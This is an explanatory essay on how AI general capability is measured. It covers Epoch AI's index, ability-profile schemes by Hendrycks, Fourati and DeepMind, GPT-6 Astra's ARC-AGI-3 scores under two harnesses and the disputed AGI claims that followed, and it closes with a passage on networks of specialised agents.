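On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27% and one with a capability of 150 should score 73%. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. This reduces the problem of saturation, because new models can take harder tests and still be placed on the same scale as older ones.

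The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores have no maximum. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks.

A single number can summarize a model's scores because benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. It notes that correlations will be higher when the models span many years, because almost any test ranks a 2019 model below a 2025 one.

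In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained only about half the variance, well below Krakauer's 90%. Epoch's benchmarks were more varied, and it had to estimate many missing scores from similar models. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at using computers to carry out tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch suggests that this reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on coding and similar work.

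The index has no point at which a model becomes general. A specialised system can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field, and a system tested on fewer than four benchmarks normally gets no general score. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can show differences that aren't visible in the general score. For example, a model could score 160 in mathematics and 155 on the general index because it does worse on other benchmarks.

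### From correlated scores to connected abilities

All these studies compare models with one another, so they can't show whether the abilities inside any one model are connected. Studies of *g* in people have the same limitation. The side-by-side program produced a strong general factor when it ran on computers of different speeds. Yearly improvements to its separate parts would also produce one, and release date alone would then explain that factor.

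A larger budget could have the same effect, since a company with more money can buy more computing power, mathematics problems and programming examples. Shared data is another possible cause, because language models learn from overlapping collections of text. A model trained on a better selection could improve on many tests at once, much as people with more of Thomson's independent elements would. Krakauer acknowledges that shared training text or steady progress might produce a general factor without a shared mechanism. Mutualism is also possible if learning one skill helps a model learn others during training, but test scores from finished models don't show how they learned.

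Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, and companies work on each separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for a contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

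If companies stopped working on a particular skill, it would keep improving with the others in the deep world but stall in the contingent one. Epoch suggests finding an unusual benchmark that developers haven't prepared for and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it.

Experiments on one model could separate these explanations. If researchers trained a copy of a model only on programming and its mathematics also improved, that would be evidence of transfer. To test for integration, they would still have to cut connections inside the model. They couldn't predict the result from a strong general factor, because language models can have correlated scores and also separable parts, like the specialised neurons that Han and colleagues found.

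## Scoring a system on a profile of human abilities

Benchmark statistics compare models with one another, but they don't show how close any model is to a person. Some researchers therefore want to test AI systems on each of the main human mental abilities and call a system general once it matches people on all of them. Unlike the general factor, the resulting profile describes a single system.

### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy

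The Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy, named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, is psychology's best-known map of human abilities. It has three levels, with *g* at the top. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) count 16 broad abilities below *g*, such as working memory and visual processing, and more than 80 narrow ones below those. Spatial scanning, or finding a path through a maze by eye, is a narrow ability within visual processing.

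Psychologists built the hierarchy over about a century by giving people many tests and grouping the tests whose scores rise and fall together. For example, two tests of remembering stories correlate strongly, so they count as measures of one narrow ability. Narrow abilities that correlate form a broad ability. Most intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this hierarchy, at least implicitly. In 2014, Hernández-Orallo noted that the abilities in the hierarchy roughly match the fields in an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning, perception and language.

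### Ten abilities at 10% each

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors turned the hierarchy into a score in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They left out six broad abilities (by Jolakoski and colleagues' count) that concern the body or particular senses, because they wanted to measure a mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

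Each of the ten remaining abilities contributes up to 10% of the total, and a system that reaches 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
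| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a few made-up words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Decide which flat shape folds into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
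| Speed | React as soon as a signal appears | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 gained 30 points, mostly in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. In reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, and half marks for discovering rules from examples. It got no marks for adaptation, which the researchers test with a card-sorting game where the player must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

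Neither model could store new information over the long term. Both retrieved ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding invented facts, for instance when someone asks about a Napoleonic campaign in South Africa that never happened. Both got full marks on three of the ten speed tests (reading, writing and arithmetic) and zero on the rest.

These scores involve judgement because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of supplying a fixed exam, and evaluators can use the best tests available at the time. Companies therefore can't train a model on the exact questions, but two evaluators could give the same model different totals. AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms* reported an earlier GPT-5 score of 58%.

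In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so its profiles are out of date as a guide to current models, especially on abilities such as vision and memory that companies have been working to improve.

### When an average hides a missing ability

Many products make up for a model's weak abilities with its strong ones. A user can paste a whole project into the context window, the text the model can read at once, so that the model doesn't have to remember yesterday's work. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". They argue that it is expensive and fails when a task depends on weeks of experience. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile as well as the total.

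Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average itself, because it lets excellence in one ability cancel out failure in another. Fourati replaces it with the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the *n* abilities. When *p* is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the scores multiplied together. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/s for each score. Lower values of *p* give more influence to the weakest ability, and as *p* approaches −∞, the result approaches the lowest score.

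Suppose one system scores 90 on nine abilities and 10 on the tenth, while another scores 82 on all ten. The second system's arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all 82. The first system's arithmetic mean is also 82, or (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 90⁹ × 10, or about 72, and its harmonic mean is 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10), or 50.

Fourati doesn't choose a single exponent. The final score is the average height of the curve as *p* goes from −1 to 1, which is half the area beneath it:

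area score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 90, one at 10 | 82 | 72 | 50 | 70 |
| All ten abilities at 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 |

On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% (the earlier figure) to 24%. Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles on which two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support for the measure, since percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

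A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Without that replacement, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of the reported 16%. Fourati gives the number as a millionth on a scale from 0 to 100, which would produce about 10%, but the reported figure fits a millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. The area score depends less on this choice, but it changes very quickly when an ability score is just above zero. If GPT-5 had managed 1% of the long-term storage tasks instead of none, its area score would have risen from 24% to about 36%, while its average would have gained a tenth of a point.

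The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the abilities. GPT-5's ordinary score for on-the-spot reasoning is 70%, but Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean of the five parts is 19%, because GPT-5 scored zero on one of them, adaptation. Fourati takes this as evidence that the original scores are too generous. Almost any ability would look poor, though, if an evaluator divided it into enough parts to include one complete failure.

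People's abilities don't all limit one another as the stricter averages assume. A deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing and lose the 2% for auditory working memory, for a total of at most 88%. The geometric mean would be zero, or close to it with Fourati's adjustment, yet deaf people plainly have general intelligence. They can use sight for much of what other people do by hearing, including language. A person who couldn't form new memories would struggle much more to find a substitute. No single exponent can represent the fact that some abilities can compensate for others and some can't.

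Fourati also cites the positive manifold as evidence that human abilities reinforce one another, but Thomson's independent elements would produce it too. Particular tasks give a better reason to penalise gaps. For example, a system that can't store memories can't learn a job over several months, however good it is at mathematics.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a second scheme based on human abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). The scheme draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as test scores. Shane Legg, who proposed universal intelligence with Hutter, is a co-author.

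The framework has eight basic faculties: perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing speech, text or actions), metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting habits). Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, use several basic ones together.

DeepMind's list also has ten entries, but it differs considerably from Hendrycks's. Mathematics is worth a tenth of Hendrycks's total, while in DeepMind's scheme it is a small part of reasoning and of problem solving. Hendrycks counts speed as an ability, but DeepMind would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware.

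To apply the framework, researchers would first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that its developers have never seen and that an independent group has checked. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had completed secondary school. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of those people the system beat on each faculty. A system that did better than 700 of 1,000 people on the memory tasks would score 70 for memory.

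The paper illustrates this with three invented systems and scores no real ones. Burnell and colleagues say existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. To fill these gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Until researchers have built the missing tests and collected the human results, the framework provides no evidence about how general any system is.

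### Testing abilities in combination

The composite faculties come closest to testing integration because doing well on them takes more than one basic faculty. According to the framework, problem solving involves understanding the problem, retrieving relevant knowledge, breaking the problem into smaller goals, planning a series of actions and carrying them out. Each stage depends on the results of earlier ones. The letter from Georgia is a problem of this kind, so the side-by-side program would fail it even with high scores for language, chess and planning.

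Social cognition similarly requires someone to notice an expression or tone of voice, infer what the other person believes or wants, and choose a suitable response. The framework also includes multi-sensory integration under perception, such as matching a sound to the object that made it, and recommends testing it for every combination of senses.

A system that scores high on the basic faculties but low on problem solving would seem to have trouble combining its abilities. The percentages in a DeepMind profile aren't enough to establish this, because percentiles can't be multiplied like the success rates in the experiments on combined skills. A system that beats 80% of people at memory and 80% at reasoning won't necessarily beat 64% of them at a task that requires both. Researchers would also need the underlying success rates on simple and combined tasks that are otherwise alike.

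A system could also score high because a company trained one component specifically on social situations, and that component might do well without using the system's general memory or reasoning. Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system can do and remain neutral about how. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often keep its inner workings secret and the parts may not be separable. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to use the system, but it means the test doesn't involve removing parts or cutting connections.

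### Ten unconnected parts

Ten specialists and a dispatcher could therefore produce a perfectly balanced profile, as long as each test requires just one ability. Fourati's measure would not detect this. The paper calls it a measure of "coherence", but it measures only how even the scores are, so ten unconnected programs that each scored 82 would get an area score of 82.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the ten abilities are "deeply interdependent" and that many of their tests require several at once. Recognising an object in a picture takes both vision and knowledge, and in one working-memory test the system must follow pictures and sounds at the same time. A system that passes every test is therefore unlikely to lack integration completely, but passing does not show how far the integration extends. The system could connect vision with knowledge and still be unable to use either in planning.

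Defenders could also say that integration doesn't matter if the system can do everything a person can, but that reply works only if the tests cover everything, and they can't. It is therefore important how the system handles kinds of task that are not on the list. To learn something new and keep it, a system needs adaptation and long-term memory storage. GPT-5 scored zero on both. Together they make up 11% of Hendrycks's total, so a system with neither could still score 89%.

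### Using people as the template

Both schemes assume that the main divisions of human ability are the right ones for a machine. Psychologists derived the Cattell–Horn–Carroll hierarchy from differences between people, so it could omit an ability that every healthy person has. DeepMind's framework reduces this risk by drawing on a wider range of evidence. For example, it lists metacognition and attention as separate abilities, while Hendrycks's list of ten does not.

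A human template may also include things that a general system doesn't need. *What General Intelligence Requires* suggests keeping a requirement only if a system without it couldn't learn whole areas of competence. Rhythm and musical judgement, worth 1% each in Hendrycks's scheme, would probably fail that test. A template can also leave out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit their categories.

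Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance across whatever range of tasks matters, instead of using a fixed list of abilities. They don't assume that an inner trait called intelligence explains this performance. Someone still has to decide which tasks to include and how common each one is. Universal intelligence has a similar problem because it depends on the choice of reference machine.

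Defenders of a human template can reasonably answer that people are the only example of general intelligence anyone can study, and that most tasks people want an AI system to do were designed for human abilities. A serious gap in the profile is therefore a reason to expect failures in practice, though Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test this. The template is more useful for finding such gaps than for proving that a system with a different profile lacks general intelligence.

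A critic's post, *a bad definition of agi*, complains that language models lack a quality that most people have but nobody has defined. Its example is a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. This might be a failure of social cognition, which DeepMind's framework could detect. A test of ability could not find the missing quality if it had no effect on any task.

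### Choosing a pass mark

The weights affect which systems pass, and researchers disagree about them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five areas from the same hierarchy and gives half the total to sensorimotor ability, because its authors think the body is central to human thought. A program with no body that scored 90 in each of the other four areas would get 45 overall. Hendrycks's scheme ignores movement and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

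*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises their definition for naming a precise comparison group, the well-educated adult. But the definition doesn't say whether performing only when prompted is enough. The pass mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100% represents mastery of every tested ability, and many well-educated adults would fall short in music, mental rotation or calculus.

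DeepMind's framework has a similar problem with the median, the score that half the people in the sample exceed. It describes a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as likely to do well in many real situations. Most people with general intelligence would fail this standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Even if every pair correlated at 0.5, which is typical of human test scores, and the scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 11 would.

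Burnell and colleagues avoid declaring any one profile to be AGI. They say that even a system that beat 99% of people on every faculty would need further study, because no sample of tasks captures everything people can do. A single cut-off could also change a system's classification when nothing important about its intelligence had changed. In one of Hendrycks's speed tests, worth 1% of the total score, the system draws as many circles as it can with a mouse in 20 seconds. A system on 99% could become AGI by drawing circles faster.

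## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and where the tested system ends

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a test of learning unfamiliar games, and 99.9% on the same test with different software around it. Executives soon announced that artificial general intelligence had arrived, but the test's designers declined to. They disagree partly about what general intelligence is and partly about which score should count as Astra's.

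### Intelligence as efficient learning

The test grew out of an argument by François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two chess programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from a hundred million. By this definition, the first is more intelligent. A system also gets more credit for tasks that differ more from those it has already seen.

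Chollet thinks skill by itself is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can "buy" it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so when a person plays well, we can assume she learned it with abilities that would help her learn many other things. We can't assume this of Deep Blue, whose engineers supplied much of what it needed. Chollet concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. Unfamiliar tasks are the proper test because a system can't rely on skills its developers supplied in advance.

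*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it is everything people mean by the word. That doubt seems fair, since an elderly judge who is slow to learn new software may still reason very well about a case.

Chollet's first test used puzzles in which the solver had to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which makes the real ones more familiar to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, suggests that this has happened. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention it.

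The foundation's third test, ARC-AGI-3, therefore uses interactive games. Skill at the puzzles does not guarantee skill at the games. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on the second set of puzzles and 7.8% on the games, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

### Playing and scoring a game

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player receives no instructions and has to discover the controls and the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned so far.

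In the game s5i5, for example, certain cells rotate coloured mechanisms or change their length, and Astra had to find these cells by experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reproduces some of the notes Astra kept in its own shorthand. One note lists the coordinates of the cells that control a mechanism. Another, from the eighth level, is a plan to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour-10 mechanism to 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to 1.

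ARC Prize divides this work into exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. Each depends on the results of the others. For example, Astra could not use a mechanism in a plan until it had identified what the mechanism did. The games therefore test these abilities together, unlike many items in an ability profile.

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the player's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

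level score = (*h* ÷ *a*)², where *h* ÷ *a* counts as at most 1.15

To set the baseline, ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, ARC Prize takes the median number of actions among those who finished. If two numbers are in the middle, it uses the higher one. A player who takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking between actions does not affect the score.

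Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a player matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, the score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. Scoring levels separately keeps long levels from obscuring performance on the others. In a game called vc33, the first level takes fewer than 5 actions and the sixth about 50, so a total for the whole game would barely reflect performance on the first.

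When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people completed each game, not that a typical person would complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 harder, semi-private games that it does not release. The March 2026 score below comes from the paper's April revision.

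| Month in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra, run with the Provider Adapter at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Differences in score therefore mostly reflect how many games a model figures out.

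### What the two harnesses keep

In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. The harness also deleted the oldest part of this record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 frames, while Astra's run through s5i5 lasted more than 200.

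OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the private reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much output. ARC Prize replied, The Decoder reported, that it used a standard set-up without any company's special settings to keep comparisons fair.

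By September, ARC Prize had decided to report results both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter for Astra preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with each at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
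| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra had to work out much of the game again before every action, so extra reasoning helped a lot. With the adapter, it could build on earlier work, and the reasoning setting hardly mattered. The adapter runs were also about 3.7 times faster on the games that Astra solved both ways.

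The gain in the bottom row is harder to explain. If Astra does no private reasoning on that setting, the adapter has none to preserve, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Compaction may therefore matter more than preserved reasoning, but ARC Prize does not report a run with only one of the two. Oddly, Astra also scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. It may have done more of its thinking in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

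### Memory or outside help

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes much of Astra's score to the harness. It notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also criticises a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

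ARC Prize originally had good reason to exclude special harnesses, because a harness can contain its designers' knowledge of a game, and the score then partly measures that knowledge. In one variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with and without the harness, so the help did not generalise. A harness can even do everything itself, like one ARC Prize has published that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

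The adapter is a different kind of harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary, but according to TNW it relies on documented features that any developer can use. OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. These features preserve what the model has worked out without adding any strategy for the games.

If memory is part of a mind, Astra with the adapter is the right system to test. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard harness gave Astra a scratch pad without that memory. Someone who forgot her reasoning after every move and had to rely on her notes would probably score badly too, and few people would conclude that she couldn't learn the game.

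ARC Prize can fairly reply that a future AGI should solve the games with the Standard harness, because the notes can carry all the information it needs. Deciding what to write down is an ability, and Astra's score of 62.7% shows that it was much better at this than earlier models. That is a good reason to publish the Standard score too, but not to treat it as the only measure of what Astra can learn.

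*ARC-AGI-3* also predicted that the boundary between model and harness would move. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outside researchers applied to language models, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. If OpenAI built compaction into its next model too, a tester might have no harness left to remove. The model would then get the credit that had gone to the harness, though the combined system would work much as before.

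### Separating the model from the harness

Researchers need to test several models with several harnesses on the same unfamiliar games to find out what the model and the harness each contribute. If a weak model and a strong one both score near 100% with the adapter, the adapter supplies most of what the games require. If only the strong model does, the adapter mainly lets that model use an ability it already has.

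The published scores allow a rough version of this comparison. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. Astra scored 37 points lower without those features, so both the model and the features contributed to its result. On the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points, so the change of model seems to have mattered more than the change of harness. However, OpenAI ran Sol's test itself, and the two set-ups may have differed in other ways.

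Other results suggest that a more elaborate harness can raise scores further. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The developers of Strands Agents, a software toolkit, report that the same model scored 99.95% with their own harness, compared with its official score of 30.16%. But outside teams cannot normally obtain the semi-private games, so *Schema* (2026), a study of agents that write programs to model each game, used the 25 public ones. A high score on public games is hard to interpret unless the developers show that nobody adapted the harness to those games.

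*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses a better design. It tests four versions of an agent with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize could do the same with Sol and Astra in both harnesses, and add a run with compaction alone. It could also swap the models' notes halfway through a game. If Sol played well with Astra's notes, its main weakness would be working out the rules. If it still played badly, it would have trouble using rules that another model had worked out.

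The difference between Astra's two scores is also relevant to the connection claim. The Standard harness leaves the model unchanged but cuts one route between its earlier and later thinking. Astra then failed to earn more than a third of the available credit on unfamiliar games. This is broader evidence than the ablation of attention heads in Claude, which affected an unusual kind of self-report. But the cut also removed information, and the route connects one model's thoughts at different times, so the result doesn't show that general capability depends on exchanges between specialised subsystems.

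It is also unclear which ability limits a model's score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception matters more than planning, while *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the TR87 result that models could perceive the games well enough. A model that misreads the grid will explore and plan badly even if it is otherwise good at both.

### The claims that followed

At the launch of Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and possibly to this model, Live Science reported. In another interview, he said he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived.

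ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the games, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

The AGI Society, a research association, examined the claims on 10 September in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The paper notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For the imitation game, it found evidence only from earlier GPT models. Other proposed abilities had not been tested directly on Astra. For one of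 the listed tests, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and set a threshold, saying that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Astra's results on other tests were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on one of automating work. TNW reported that Astra's overall score on an index run by the research firm Artificial Analysis was the same as its predecessor's. A system that had suddenly become general would probably have improved on that index too, although the firm replaced that version with a harder one the next day.

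The AGI Society raised a second question about where the tested system ends. In the same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped check it. The society points out that Astra does not necessarily have an ability that OpenAI has demonstrated with several systems.

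Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the arrival of AGI much earlier, with the first large language models (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, 2026). He separates generality from level of performance, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while an early language model was general but not very good. This useful distinction resembles Yudkowsky's weak but complete mind. Agüera y Arcas also says that language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in these models. Han and colleagues' later experiments count against this, since silencing a model's language neurons barely affected its reasoning.

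Two other veterans of the field told Musser that current systems still fall short. Ben Goertzel found that Astra worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. His objection follows from Chollet's definition, which takes prior experience into account. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a model takes within a game but not the data it learned from beforehand. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, part of its score would come from that training, and outsiders can't check this without seeing the training data.

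### Other models reach the ceiling

Within about ten weeks, several other models had scores close to Astra's. ARC Prize lists 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November. The list omits the harness used for each score, so it is unclear whether these models would match Astra under the same conditions. Many other models still score much lower on the games. In November, the smaller Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the second set of puzzles but 2.55% on the games.

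GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 but did not improve as much elsewhere. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports user complaints that the model interrupted long tasks with strange questions, repeated steps in loops and gave answers that were hard to interpret. It scored the same as GPT-6 Astra on a programming index and trailed Fable 5.2 by 62 to 65 on a general index. In December, the blogger thezvi judged it intelligent but less useful than before in many ways (*AI #197*). User complaints are weak evidence, but short games with fixed rules could easily fail to show that a model loses track of long tasks.

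### Recognising the change when it happens

Brockman's remark resembles the hindsight claim, but the Astra case gives that claim only limited support. Astra's improvement was clear at the time, because ARC Prize measured it and published the result on the day of the launch. The foundation had also said in advance that beating the test meant matching human efficiency on private games the system had never seen, and Astra did so with the adapter.

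Brockman expects the date to become clear later, but it will not if people still mean different things by AGI. Agüera y Arcas, Huang and Knoop drew three different conclusions from much the same evidence in September. They disagreed mainly about what counts as AGI, and they could have settled on a definition before Astra existed.

Sol, the earlier model, scored 7.8% in early July, which looked at the time like a failure to learn. Later that month, OpenAI changed two settings and Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled. The official test had failed to measure much of the ability Sol already had. A low score can therefore mean that testers have disconnected something the system needs, and they may not find out until someone tries a different harness.

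## General capability from networks of specialised agents

A group of AI systems might be general even if none of its members is. An aircraft manufacturer can design, build and sell a plane, although no employee could do all three. The AI systems in such a group would be agents in the modern sense, programs that carry out whole tasks.

### From services to a patchwork

Eric Drexler described an early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superhuman capability to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task, rather than from one all-purpose machine. Some of the services would develop new services, so the collection could expand the range of tasks it performs.

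In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose the patchwork AGI hypothesis, that AGI may first appear in a network of agents with complementary skills. An agent that received a task would pass it to whichever member had the best skills or tools for it, or split it up if no member could do it all. They expect economics to favour such networks, because the most powerful model is too expensive for most jobs and businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough.

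Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, delegates the search for market news and company filings to Agent B. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends in those figures, using the market news as context. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. They conclude that the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can.

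The agents are integrated, because D needs C's figures and C needs B's filings. But B, C and D differ mainly in their tools (a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter), and Agent A might be able to write the report by itself if it had all three. The example therefore shows why the tools have to work together, but not why the job needs four agents.

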